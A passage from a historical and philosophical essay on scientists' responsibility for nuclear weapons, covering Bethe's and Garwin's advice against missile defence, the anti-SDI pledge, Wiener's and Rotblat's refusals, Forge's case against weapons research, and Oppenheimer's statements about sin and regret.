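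Garwin and von Hippel write that the article educated hundreds of physicists, who took its arguments to their communities and to Congress. They say this helped force President Richard Nixon to negotiate the 1972 treaty limiting each superpower to two defended sites. Garwin was judging his own work, but Bridger also thinks the scientists' largely technical case swayed Congress. All four former presidential science advisers testified against Nixon's version of the system in 1970. The physicists were also lucky that the Pentagon had planned to put the rockets in the suburbs of Chicago, Boston and Seattle, because residents who feared a nuclear accident made Congress much more willing to listen.

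Advisers who spoke out while still in office risked losing their positions. In 1970 Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, thought that members who could not support a president's policies should resign. Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority statement against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now Nixon's science adviser and called himself "a soldier" bound to support the president's decision. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Bridger cites two physicists who thought that Nixon's frustration with Garwin was partly to blame.

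The loss mattered ten years later, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. The program, soon known as Star Wars, was supposed to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Reagan had not consulted his science council, a much weaker body than PSAC, and the physicist John Bardeen resigned from it in protest. Teller, however, had been urging Reagan to pursue missile defence since the late 1960s.

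Bethe was a guest at the White House on the evening of the speech, and Teller lobbied him there for his support. Bethe turned down a television interview that night because he had not yet worked out whether one of Teller's ideas, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, might overcome the old objections. He soon concluded that it would not. To hit Soviet missiles while their engines were burning, the laser would have to climb high enough to have a line of sight to them over the curve of the earth. The Soviets could build engines that burned out sooner, inside the atmosphere, where X-rays cannot travel far.

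In 1984 Bethe, Garwin, Gottfried and others published a report criticising space-based missile defence that greatly overstated how many satellites it would need. Gottfried found the error and the group disclosed it at once. The corrected figures still showed that the Soviets could defeat the system for much less than it would cost to build.

According to Garwin and von Hippel, this criticism contributed significantly to the loss of support in Congress, and Star Wars eventually lost most of its funding. The end of the Cold War presumably contributed too. But the critics' success did not last. In his nineties Bethe wrote to President Clinton opposing another missile defence system, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

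### Oppenheimer in the government

Oppenheimer had tried to influence policy from the inside ten years before Bethe joined PSAC. He chaired the General Advisory Committee from 1947 to 1952 and also sat on Pentagon committees. According to the London Review of Books, visitors to his office had to leave the room when he took a secret call, and many people thought he enjoyed this. But Truman overruled him on the hydrogen bomb, the question he cared about most.

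The order against public discussion then left Oppenheimer with a choice that Bethe, who was only a consultant, did not face. Oppenheimer could have resigned and said as much as secrecy allowed, as Robert Bacher was doing, but he kept his position and said nothing publicly. Later he asked what to make of a civilisation that could not talk about "killing almost everybody, except in prudential and game-theoretic terms". It was a good question, but in 1950 he had been one of the few people who could have raised it with authority, and he had decided that keeping his access mattered more than speaking out.

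Oppenheimer's influence as a government adviser did not last. The government suspended his clearance in December 1953, and a three-man board heard the case against him the following spring. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission also ruled against him by four votes to one. It based its decision on his character and associations rather than his advice. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented. In 2022 the Department of Energy vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

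The decision ended Oppenheimer's influence inside the government, and an adviser who followed the case might well have worried that his own confidential advice would come up at a hearing. But Bridger finds that veterans of the Manhattan Project, many of whom had opposed the campaign against Oppenheimer, welcomed the new advisory posts after Sputnik. Bethe had testified for Oppenheimer in 1954, during Eisenhower's presidency, and by 1957 he was working for Eisenhower.

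### Schweber's comparison and Shapin's reply

Silvan Schweber thinks Bethe kept his integrity through these years because his standing did not depend on the government. Bethe continued to do original physics, which Schweber calls "the anchor of his integrity", and had a community of colleagues and students at Cornell. Oppenheimer gave up research to run an institute and advise officials, so he had little to fall back on when officials turned against him. In a review of Schweber's book *In the Shadow of the Bomb*, Lanouette describes the two lives as mirror images. Before the war, Oppenheimer had a lively circle at Berkeley while Bethe was something of a loner. Afterwards, Bethe had the circle, and Oppenheimer faced his political enemies almost alone.

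Schweber's main evidence is how Oppenheimer and Bethe treated colleagues accused of Communist sympathies. In Lanouette's summary, Oppenheimer was too afraid of his conservative critics to defend his former student Bernard Peters in public, even though his own casual remarks had prompted the attacks. Bethe stood up for Philip Morrison, his colleague at Cornell, when alumni and board members wanted to get rid of him.

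In his *London Review of Books* essay, the historian of science Steven Shapin replies that Bethe's defence of Morrison was spirited but not pure. Bethe told Cornell's acting president that Morrison's "charitable attitude" to Soviet disarmament proposals had annoyed him, and he agreed that the university should restrain what Morrison said about politics. Bethe was also speaking to a university committee, which was less frightening than the House Committee on Un-American Activities.

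Shapin is persuasive about the two men's characters. We don't know how Bethe would have behaved in front of a hostile congressional committee with a past like Oppenheimer's. But Schweber seems to be right that independence helps. An adviser with a career he values elsewhere can say unwelcome things because he can do without his access. Garwin, who had a job at IBM, is a good example. Bridger observes that later presidents drew more of their advisers from military and industrial work, and that these advisers were less independent and more often approved what the administration already wanted. But independence only makes it easier to speak and to refuse. Bethe had his physics and his friends at Cornell in 1952, and he still spent months that year designing the hydrogen bomb.

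### When influence is an excuse

An adviser's influence may justify staying if he does enough good, and the hope of doing good may at least partly excuse him if he fails. But an adviser who achieves nothing can always say that things would have been worse without him, and nobody can test that claim.

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the explosives at Los Alamos and later advised Eisenhower, opposed the Vietnam War. He still helped to plan an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese troops, because he thought it would reduce the fighting and help end the war sooner. Bridger writes that military leaders instead used the research to promote the outcomes he had wanted to prevent. By staying involved, he had given the generals a new tool. He then resigned without protest, so the public learned nothing from his departure.

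Scientists can also help a policy just by serving as advisers. The physicist Frank von Hippel argued that the Johnson and Nixon administrations increasingly used scientists "to give political decisions the appearance of objectivity". A scientist who argues against a policy in private but keeps quiet in public may, on balance, make it easier to carry out.

Bethe disagreed openly and helped to obtain two treaties. But he had to defend his work designing the hydrogen bomb, and it is doubtful that he needed to do that work to be heard. Isidor Rabi, who had called the bomb evil in 1949 and did not help to design it, pressed Eisenhower for a test ban while serving on the same committee as Bethe. Bethe could answer that his knowledge of weapons let him check Teller's claims for himself, and that politicians listened to him partly because he had built bombs. If so, his work on the hydrogen bomb helped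 him give advice later, but that hardly shows that the advice justified the work.

### Born, Meitner and Wiener

Marnham writes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born, who had taught Oppenheimer at Göttingen, and Lise Meitner were among the few leading physicists who refused to take any part in the wartime bomb. Both were refugees from Hitler and had as much reason as Bethe to fear a German weapon. Their refusals show that fear of Germany did not force physicists to work on the bomb.

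Born's and Meitner's refusals do not seem to have slowed the project. Meitner's nephew Otto Frisch went to Los Alamos, and so did Klaus Fuchs, who had been Born's assistant in Edinburgh. One could also object that Born and Meitner left others to protect them. If Germany had been close to a bomb, their safety would have depended on physicists who had not refused. But it is not dishonest to benefit from an act one thinks wrong, unless one secretly counts on others to do it.

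After the war, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused to give a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company a paper he had written for the government during the war. In his reply, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published as *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) acknowledged that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but said the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the scientists who made the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it. He would not help to bomb or poison defenceless people, so he had to be careful about who received his ideas.

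Wiener knew that the researcher could get the paper from the government, so he called his refusal a "pro forma" protest. He wrote the letter to raise the question in public and let other scientists decide for themselves. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This was a more serious commitment because nobody else had that work yet.

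The socialist writer Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that people with lower moral standards had attacked him with better logic. Wiener's weakest point was his factual claim that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and gave no protection to civilians at home. Armies later used them to shoot down bombers and to hit single bridges. He might still have refused to work on them, but he would have had to weigh some good uses against the bad ones.

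Wiener, a famous professor of mathematics, had fairly little to lose by refusing, but other scientists had more. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, an essay from the Cold War, points out that military agencies directly or indirectly paid for most scientific jobs. If many scientists had refused military work, they would have had to leave science, because civilian laboratories could not have taken them all. This suggests judging a young physicist with a family less harshly than a tenured one, though it doesn't make every military project acceptable.

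### Where refused work goes

A refusal can also move the work to people who are less troubled by it. During the Vietnam War, protests made some leading universities wary of military research. Through Project THEMIS, the Pentagon spent $88 million in three years on universities in 42 states, choosing departments that had done little defence work. Bridger cites one scholar who thinks the protests were an important cause of the project, though President Johnson also had other reasons for wanting to spread research money around the country.

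In 1970 Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, told representatives of large defence contractors that his students were more sympathetic to business, and that companies that hired them could avoid "many of the extremist attitudes" found elsewhere. The university's research contracts grew greatly over the following decade. The protesters had kept some military work off their own campuses, but some of it moved a few miles across the river to Northeastern, where people raised fewer objections.

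That is a real drawback, though how serious it is depends on the work. Moving a routine contract across town may change nothing. But if the scientists who leave would have warned of a danger or refused an order, the project may become worse without them. An opponent of the war could reply that staying would have meant helping with it every day in the hope of an occasional chance to object, which was roughly Kistiakowsky's experience.

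### The pledge against Star Wars money

In the spring of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began organising the largest refusal of the 1980s. They collected signatures from scientists who promised "neither to solicit nor accept" money from the Star Wars programme. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the pledge. The signers argued that no defence could reliably protect the American population, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that unclassified university research would become secret.

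Their most interesting argument was that taking the money would give the programme legitimacy just when it needed support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in every application for funds. This made the scientists harder to replace, because the Pentagon could find other people to do the calculations more easily than it could replace the reputation of a leading physics department. MIT's president, Paul Gray, also thought the Pentagon was using contracts to suggest that universities endorsed the programme, and he told graduating students in 1985, "This university will not be so used."

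The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By 13 May 1986 the organisers counted 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students among the signers, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Many signers ordinarily accepted other military funding, so they were refusing a particular programme rather than weapons research in general.

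Petitions attract people who feel strongly, so a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society is a useful check:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a Star Wars system | 23% | 62% |
| Testing one | 43% | 49% |
| Basic laboratory research on it | 77% | 21% |

Most physicists therefore agreed with the signers that the country should not build the system, but did not object to the kind of research the signers were refusing to do. These views were compatible, since a physicist might think the research harmless and still dislike what the Pentagon would make of his taking part in it.

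Scientists in industrial and national laboratories were in a harder position because they seldom controlled where their money came from. For some of them, signing would have meant promising to resign, so their own petition asked Congress only to limit the programme. A spokesman for the Star Wars office replied that few people in the wider technical and engineering community had signed anything, and that very little of the work was basic research. The office's science branch had also received about three thousand inquiries from researchers soon after it began recruiting in 1985.

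About 90 scientists joined a group in favour of the programme. Its acting chairman, Frederick Seitz, had signed the 1950 statement with Bethe asking the United States not to use the hydrogen bomb first. Another supporter was John Wheeler, who had once struggled to recruit theorists for that bomb. Thomsen also reprints parts of a statement by participants at a seminar in Washington, who found defence "morally preferable" to the existing threat of mutual destruction. That is a serious moral argument, and a defence that worked would have had considerable merit. The signers of the pledge mostly denied that it would work, so their refusal depended on a technical judgement, about which physicists knew more than most people.

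### Rotblat, Pugwash and scientists' oaths

Joseph Rotblat refused to keep working on weapons but still influenced policy on them. After the war he gave up nuclear physics for medical physics and became a professor at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. In 1957 he helped to start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament in private. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His example suggests that scientists can be heard on weapons policy without working on weapons, though Pugwash relied on members whose governments listened to them.

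In his Nobel lecture Rotblat called for a voluntary oath for scientists, like doctors' Hippocratic oath. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed a similar oath in 1968, in which students would promise to advance knowledge and respect their teachers, but to put loyalty to humanity first. Rotblat later endorsed a shorter pledge by a student branch of Pugwash, whose signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". By 2000 people had drafted at least sixteen oaths for scientists or engineers.

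It is not clear that Rotblat could have kept this promise himself. In 1939 he proposed work on an atomic bomb, and in 1995 he still thought that making it had been necessary. The pledge is too short to settle whether threatening harm counts as intending it. If it does, the pledge rules out his 1939 proposal. If it does not, he could say that he had intended only to deter Hitler, but a weapons scientist in almost any country could also claim to intend only deterrence, and the pledge would exclude hardly anyone.

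Critics at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2000 worried that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did, and that people might use one to suppress research. The first worry is reasonable, since nobody can expel a physicist from physics as a medical council can strike off a doctor. An oath might still help someone who already has doubts, because it is easier to refuse an order if you can point to an earlier promise.

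### Bethe's call to "cease and desist"

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe asked scientists everywhere to "cease and desist" from helping to design, improve or build any more nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. He wrote in *Letter from Nobel Laureate Hans A. Bethe* that he felt "the most intense relief" that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the war, and horror that countries had built tens of thousands of them.

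The Federation of American Scientists, which Bethe had helped to found in 1945, turned his letter into an appeal. It had never before called on scientists to stop such work. Its president, Jeremy Stone, released the appeal at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima on 25 July, with the support of Seaborg, Morrison, Weisskopf, Wilson, York and others (Federation of American Scientists, *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues*, 1995). Pugwash had considered such a call but had never made one. Observers in Hiroshima remarked that scientists find it much easier to tell governments what to do than to tell colleagues, because a colleague who disagrees will feel criticised.

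The signers disagreed about the bombing of Japan. At the same conference, Rotblat apologised to the Japanese people for the bombs and called their use unjustified. Stone objected from the floor that most scholars, and most of the federation's own scientists, rejected Rotblat's view of the history. He cited Bethe, who still believed that the bombing had saved Japanese lives. People could therefore sign the appeal without thinking that anyone at Los Alamos had done wrong in 1945.

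On 25 April 1997 Bethe wrote to President Clinton and asked him to adopt the same policy for the government. *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997), in Disarmament Diplomacy, quotes the letter at length. Bethe wanted the government to stop paying for experiments meant to produce new types of nuclear weapon, however small, and even for computer calculations and "creative thought" to that end. The printed text gives "pure-fission weapons" as his example. This must be a slip for pure *fusion* weapons, which would need no fission bomb to set them off. Bethe described the weapons as an unlikely invention, and pure fission weapons had existed since 1945.

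The 1997 letter also shows the limits of Bethe's position. He "fully" supported the programme that maintained existing American warheads, and he accepted that the country would stay able to resume testing. A physicist at Los Alamos could therefore follow his advice and still spend a career maintaining hydrogen bombs.

This was a smaller reversal than it first appears, because someone could accept Bethe's reasons in 1997 and still think he had been right in 1952. He had helped to create a new kind of weapon in 1952 because he feared that the Soviets would get it first, and there was no such race in 1997. He told Clinton that the United States already had all the designs it needed, that its own laboratories were by far the most likely to invent new ones, and that any new type would eventually spread to other countries and threaten Americans.

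Bethe had changed his view of who should act. During the Cold War he had thought that American scientists should not refuse weapons work as a group, because they would be setting themselves above elected leaders. In 1995 he publicly asked every weapons scientist in the world to stop, without waiting for governments to agree. His letter to Clinton reduced this conflict a little, because scientists who refused would not be defying the president if he adopted the same policy. But the appeal also applied to scientists in countries with few weapons and dangerous neighbours, and Bethe's reasons were much less convincing for them. A physicist who believed her country was in the position of the United States in 1942 could fairly ask why she should not work on weapons as he had.

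### Forge's case against all weapons research

The Australian philosopher John Forge thinks she should refuse anyway. He starts from the fact that weapons researchers produce designs, and designs don't wear out. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, he gives the example of Mikhail Kalashnikov, who invented the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union and was distressed in old age that people used it to kill civilians. A designer may have an excellent reason for her work, such as an invasion. But the design will still exist when the emergency is over, and she will have no control over who uses it or why. The designers of the implosion bomb feared Hitler, but Forge notes that their method became part of the huge stock of thermonuclear weapons.

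Forge combines this with the moral principle that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people unless the harm is justified. A designer cannot know that the future uses of her weapon will be justified, so she should not design it. She cannot excuse herself by saying that she only does calculations and never hurts anyone, because the purpose of a weapons laboratory is to make things that hurt people.

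Forge rejects the obvious objection that some weapons are for defence or deterrence. He argues that no weapon is defensive in itself, because an aggressor also needs to protect his troops and cities, and a missile shield could let a country strike first and then stop the weakened retaliation. A weapon's role as a deterrent doesn't last. The United States kept nuclear cruise missiles in Europe to deter a Soviet attack, and after the Cold War it put conventional warheads on cruise missiles and fired them at Iraq.

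In this 2007 article, Forge still allowed weapons research when a country faced an immediate threat. He suggested that designers keep the patents and license them to the government only until the danger had passed, which he admitted might sound utopian. His position later hardened, and in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) he holds that all weapons research should be banned. He accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, but he distinguishes building tanks from designing them. The factories built those tanks for a particular war, but anyone can reuse a design, and in 1953 Soviet forces used tanks of the same type to crush an uprising in East Germany.

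The T-34 is an awkward example for Forge. Soviet engineers designed it before the invasion, and if they had refused, the factories would have had no T-34s to build in 1941. His earlier exception for immediate threats has the same problem. Robert Watson-Watt, whom Forge mentions as an inventor moved by a dire threat, began the British work on radar in peacetime, in 1935. If he had waited for war, Britain would probably not have had a working network in 1940. The atomic bomb took more than two years even after Los Alamos opened, so a country that allows weapons research only once it is in danger may be defeated before the weapons are ready.

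If Forge is right that no weapon is purely defensive, then none is purely aggressive either, and a design that outlives its purpose may later help a victim as well as an attacker. By his own principle, harm is justified if it prevents at least as much harm, so a designer should ask which effect is likely to be greater. The answer need not be the same for a radar set, a rifle and a hydrogen bomb.

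The physicist Robert Adair gave up an exemption from military service in 1943 and was permanently disabled by machine-gun fire in 1945. In *Defending One's Country Is Moral, Too*, Adair (2001) drew on this experience to make the case for self-defence, answering letters from readers who wanted young scientists to shun military work. Ten of the roughly thirty men in his platoon had died, and he thought they had helped to secure the freedom those readers were using. He hoped some physicists would see a moral purpose in defending their country. This doesn't answer Forge's worry about what happens to a design in fifty years' time, but it is a strong reply to anyone who thinks refusing always leaves a person blameless, because people would also have died if everyone in the Allied countries had refused to design weapons in the 1930s.

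Jai Galliott, Forge's opponent in the 2021 debate, objects that if conscientious designers withdraw, a "less reputable manufacturer" may take over. He thinks people with the skill to make weapons less harmful have a duty to use it, for instance by building a weapon that recognises the Red Cross symbol and calls off the attack. This is Bethe's hope of being a force for good on the inside, applied to engineering. It should be tested the same way, by whether designers actually get to add such limits and whether buyers leave them switched on.

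Forge is more lenient about blame than his ban suggests. He does not hold Paul Mauser, who designed a rifle in 1898, responsible for the massacres that German units committed with it in the 1940s. He says a designer is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in the conflict where those killings took place. He seems to think this spares Szilard, Fermi and Frisch from responsibility for Hiroshima. But they worked on the bomb during the war in which the United States dropped it, and Fermi joined the panel that recommended using it on Japan, so at least Fermi was responsible by Forge's own test.

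His argument is strongest for new kinds of nuclear weapon, since they can do enormous harm and their designs are likely to spread. In 1997, Bethe gave Clinton much the same reason for not inventing any more of them. Bethe did not apply it to existing designs, including those he had worked on.

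## Guilt, sin and regret

In his 1995 appeal, Bethe asked weapons scientists to change what they were doing, but he did not say that he had done anything wrong himself. Oppenheimer, by contrast, is famous for saying publicly in 1947, while he chaired the committee that advised the government on nuclear weapons, that physicists had "known sin". People have treated this as a confession ever since, though it is unclear what he was confessing to.

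### The lecture of November 1947

Oppenheimer gave a memorial lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Today in Science History dates it to 25 November. The lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), was mostly about physics and began with new particles, large accelerators and how quickly the field was recovering from the war.

Oppenheimer thought most historians would agree that radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but he doubted that work like radar would by itself have troubled physicists so deeply. The bomb was different, he said, because its physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". Physicists had therefore felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting atomic weapons, supporting the work and, in large measure, achieving it. They also could not forget that the weapons, "as they were in fact used",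 had shown the inhumanity and evil of modern war. "In some sort of crude sense", he said, "the physicists have known sin", and they could never lose that knowledge.

The statement leaves out much that a confession would include. Oppenheimer spoke for "the physicists", a group that includes Max Born, who had refused to take part, and he did not mention his own actions. He said that physicists had suggested, supported and achieved the bomb, but he did not call any of this wrong. He condemned modern war but not the decision to bomb Hiroshima, and he did not say that the bomb should not have been built. He said only that physicists "felt" an intimate responsibility, and people can feel responsible for things that were not their fault.

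His point about the journals explains why physicists felt close to the bomb, but it does not show that they had done wrong, because if supplying the physics was a sin, then so was Chadwick's discovery of the neutron.

A little later in the lecture, Oppenheimer played down this responsibility. He did not dispute that a scientist should answer for the fruits of his work, but he called such responsibility "very modest" and "necessarily ineffective". In his view, it amounted to little more than telling learned people to be "properly uncomfortable", and at worst it gave scientists a pretext for meddling in subjects they knew nothing about. He said a scientist's true responsibility was "to the integrity and vigor of his science".

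In his farewell speech at Los Alamos in 1945, Oppenheimer talked as if there had been little to decide about making the bomb, but said scientists had a large responsibility for what happened next. By 1947 he had almost reversed this position. One likely reason is that his attempt to control the bomb had failed. Bird and Sherwin (2005), in *Robert Oppenheimer, the Bomb, and Nuclear Insecurity*, describe how he persuaded a government board to propose an international agency that would own every uranium mine and atomic plant. When Oppenheimer read that Truman had chosen the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, he told a friend, "We're lost." Baruch then fundamentally changed the plan's terms.

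Time reported that Oppenheimer had frankly admitted "Science's sense of guilt". It quoted his sentence about sin but left out the preceding one, about how the weapons were used, and his later remarks about how little responsibility a scientist can take. Its readers therefore got a stronger and vaguer confession than he had made.

A defender of Oppenheimer could say that he chose the word "sin" carefully. In Christian teaching, sin can be a condition as well as an act, and people can share in it without each having done a specific wrong. That would explain why he named no act and spoke for a whole profession. But this reading also makes the confession hard to respond to, because nobody can ask a person to apologise for a condition or make amends to the victims for it.

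### Pride, pleasure and credit

Freeman Dyson, a young English physicist, came to Cornell that autumn to study with Bethe. He recalls in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that most of the Los Alamos veterans there indignantly rejected Oppenheimer's remark. They thought they had done a hard and necessary job, and that anyone who had built any other lethal weapon for the war was just as guilty.

Dyson understood their anger but agreed with Oppenheimer. He thought the scientists were justified in building the bomb during a desperate war against Hitler, but had sinned because they "enjoyed building it." In the London Review of Books, Steven Shapin similarly concludes that whatever guilt there was came from their keen pleasure in the work.

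This reading doesn't fit the lecture, in which Oppenheimer did not mention enjoyment. It is also doubtful as a moral claim. A surgeon may enjoy a difficult amputation, but the pleasure does not make it wrong if the patient needed it. Enjoyment matters more if it stopped people from asking whether they should go on, but then they were at fault for not asking.

In a 1965 television interview, Oppenheimer explained that he had meant the "sin of pride", the pride of thinking that physicists knew what was good for mankind (CBS News, *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*). He was speaking eighteen years after the lecture and may have been improving on what he meant at the time, but the explanation fits his 1947 warning about scientists who meddle in other subjects. If pride was the sin, one of the clearest examples is the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb,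 which he had signed in June 1945 but did not mention.

Stanislaw Ulam thought that Oppenheimer perhaps exaggerated his own role. He remembered the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the implosion bomb, saying, "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The remark probably contains some truth, since a man who says he destroyed a city also implies that he was important enough to do it. But it concerns only his motive for professing guilt. A vain person can still be guilty, and Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory. If anything, he played down his own part in 1947 by attributing the sin to all physicists.

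### The meeting with Truman

Oppenheimer's most personal confession was probably the one he reportedly made to President Truman on 25 October 1945. No recording exists, and Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces how the story grew. Truman told it to the diplomat Dean Acheson and to David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1946. Acheson told it to the *New York Times* in 1969. Books by Nuel Davis, Peter Michelmore, Peter Goodchild and Paul Boyer give versions based on interviews.

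| Account | What Oppenheimer said | What Truman answered |
|---|---|---|
| Truman's memo to Acheson, May 1946 | His hands had blood on them "because of the discovery of atomic energy" | Not given |
| Lilienthal's journal, 11 December 1946 | "I have blood on my hands" | That the blood was on Truman's hands, and "to let me worry about that" |
| Davis, 1968 | "I feel we have blood on our hands" | Not to worry, because it would "all come out in the wash" |
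| Acheson, 1969 | "I have blood on my hands" | Not given |
| Michelmore, 1969 | "I feel I have blood on my hands" | Offered a handkerchief |
| Goodchild, about 1980 | "I have blood on my hands" | Not given |
| Boyer, 1985 | Some atomic scientists felt that they had blood on their hands | Offered a handkerchief |

Some of these details can be ruled out, or nearly so. Acheson claimed to have been at the meeting, but Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, the secretary of war. Truman did not mention a handkerchief in either of his 1946 accounts, and he is unlikely to have left out such a striking detail. An obscene version of Truman's later outburst, which spread online in 2023, apparently comes from a book of quotations whose editors used an English translation of a French translation of Acheson's English.

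Whether Oppenheimer said "I" or "we" matters more than the detail of the handkerchief. If he said "I", he was confessing for himself, whereas "we" may have meant the scientists, the government or the whole country, including Truman. In the two earliest accounts he speaks of his own hands, but both come from Truman, who wrote the memo after Oppenheimer had annoyed him again by criticising the planned tests at Bikini. Davis had interviewed Oppenheimer, so the "we" in Davis's account could be Oppenheimer's own version. Contingent Magazine points out that Oppenheimer sometimes attributed his thoughts to others. He might have told Truman that some scientists felt they had blood on their hands, and Truman might have thought he meant himself.

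Oppenheimer had gone to see Truman to argue for international control of atomic weapons. As Bird and Sherwin tell it, Truman asked him when the Russians would have a bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he did not know, Truman answered, "Never." A colleague recalled that this incomprehension had "knocked the heart out of him". Oppenheimer's remark about blood seems to have come next, and may have been partly a last attempt to make Truman see how serious the matter was.

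Truman later called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist and, according to Acheson, said that Oppenheimer hadn't set the bomb off: "I did." It was honourable of Truman to accept the decision as his own, but Oppenheimer was still partly responsible, because he had advised using the bomb and, according to Bird and Sherwin, had told the bombardiers exactly how to drop it.

### What Oppenheimer said about regret

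Oppenheimer returned to the subject for the rest of his life. In June 1946 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Britain and the United States had used atomic weapons against an enemy that was "essentially defeated". Bird and Sherwin call this an extraordinary admission. The criticism is severe, but he described the bombing as the act of two nations and did not mention that he had recommended it.

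In February 1960 the journalist Robert Cahn asked Oppenheimer whether he would have advised something different if he had known more about the Japanese government. In the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), he answers that he would at the very least have wanted a much more explicit warning, and that he thinks he would have tried to get "a negotiated peace without the use of the bomb". He adds that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan would not surrender without an invasion or something like it. The institute opened the transcript to the public in April 2026. It seems to be nearly verbatim, according to the institute's *The AIP Oppenheimer interviews* (2026), but there is no tape to check it against.

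This is an excuse rather than a confession, because he says that the advice was mistaken but that he had reasonable grounds for it at the time. In the same answer he also says, "It never was our decision, anyway." That is true, but the government had asked for his advice. He does not need this second defence, because if the advice was reasonable, he can stand by it whoever made the decision.

On 5 September of that year he arrived in Tokyo, and a reporter asked how he felt about coming to Japan as a man responsible for the bombs. As reported in Japan Today, he did not think that coming to Japan had changed his "sense of anguish" or had "fully made" him "regret" his responsibility for the bomb's technical success. He said it wasn't that he did not feel bad, only that he did not feel "worse tonight than last night". People often quote this answer as a flat statement that he did not regret his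 part in the bomb's technical success, but he was answering a question about the effect of the journey. He could still have felt some regret, and he did not say whether the bombing was right.

He sounded much firmer in 1961. PSR Arizona's *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (2023) quotes him as saying, "I carry no weight on my conscience," and adding that the use of scientists' work was a problem for governments. This is hard to reconcile with his anguish in Tokyo the year before, unless he meant that the bomb pained him but he did not blame himself for it.

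By 1965 he was again both defending the work and expressing unease about it. He told CBS that nobody who plays a meaningful part in the deaths of more than 100,000 people thinks of it with ease. The scientists had had "a great cause", he said, but their consciences should not be "entirely easy". According to CBS News, he also said he was not confident that "a better course was then open". This is less definite than what he had told Cahn, though he could have believed that he would have tried for a negotiated peace and still doubted that he would have got one.

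He never said he wished he had not made the bomb. But he changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about whether it should have been used and whether he had anything on his conscience.

### The lorry driver and the politician

Someone who confesses guilt, in the ordinary sense, is saying that they did something wrong without adequate justification or excuse. A man who promised to drive a friend to hospital and went fishing instead is guilty in this sense. But people who feel terrible about what they have done are not always saying this, and philosophers have described two other things they may mean.

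In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab would be very sorry about the death, but the driver would feel something different, because *he* killed the child. His friends would be right to tell him he was not to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed too readily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. He thought people could also feel it about something they did on purpose, and could wish they had not had to do it without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted otherwise.

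Michael Walzer described a case in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a city, and a captured leader probably knows where they are. A politician who believes torture is wrong orders him tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still be guilty of a moral crime. He thought a good politician would recognize and bear this guilt, and that doing so would show he was good.

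Many philosophers think a person can't be guilty of an act that was right, all things considered. Walzer's best reply is that the prisoner had a right not to be tortured, and saving other people did not cancel it. Similarly, someone could hold that bombing Hiroshima saved lives overall but still wronged the people it burned.

Agent-regret fits Otto Hahn best, since he discovered fission without meaning to help anyone make a weapon. It fits weapons scientists less well because, unlike the lorry driver, who did not want to hit anyone, the people at Los Alamos were trying to build something that could destroy a city. If their work was wrong, calling their feelings agent-regret would misdescribe that work as an accident.

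Still, it is the closest match for what Oppenheimer said in Tokyo, and for much of what he told Cahn. He said it would have been "very all right" if the Trinity test had failed in a way that proved nobody could make such a bomb. He could wish the world had been different without wishing he had refused the job. He also recalled walking into the desert an hour or so after the explosion and finding a turtle on its back, probably knocked over by the blast. He turned it over because it seemed to him that "we had done enough harm for one night".

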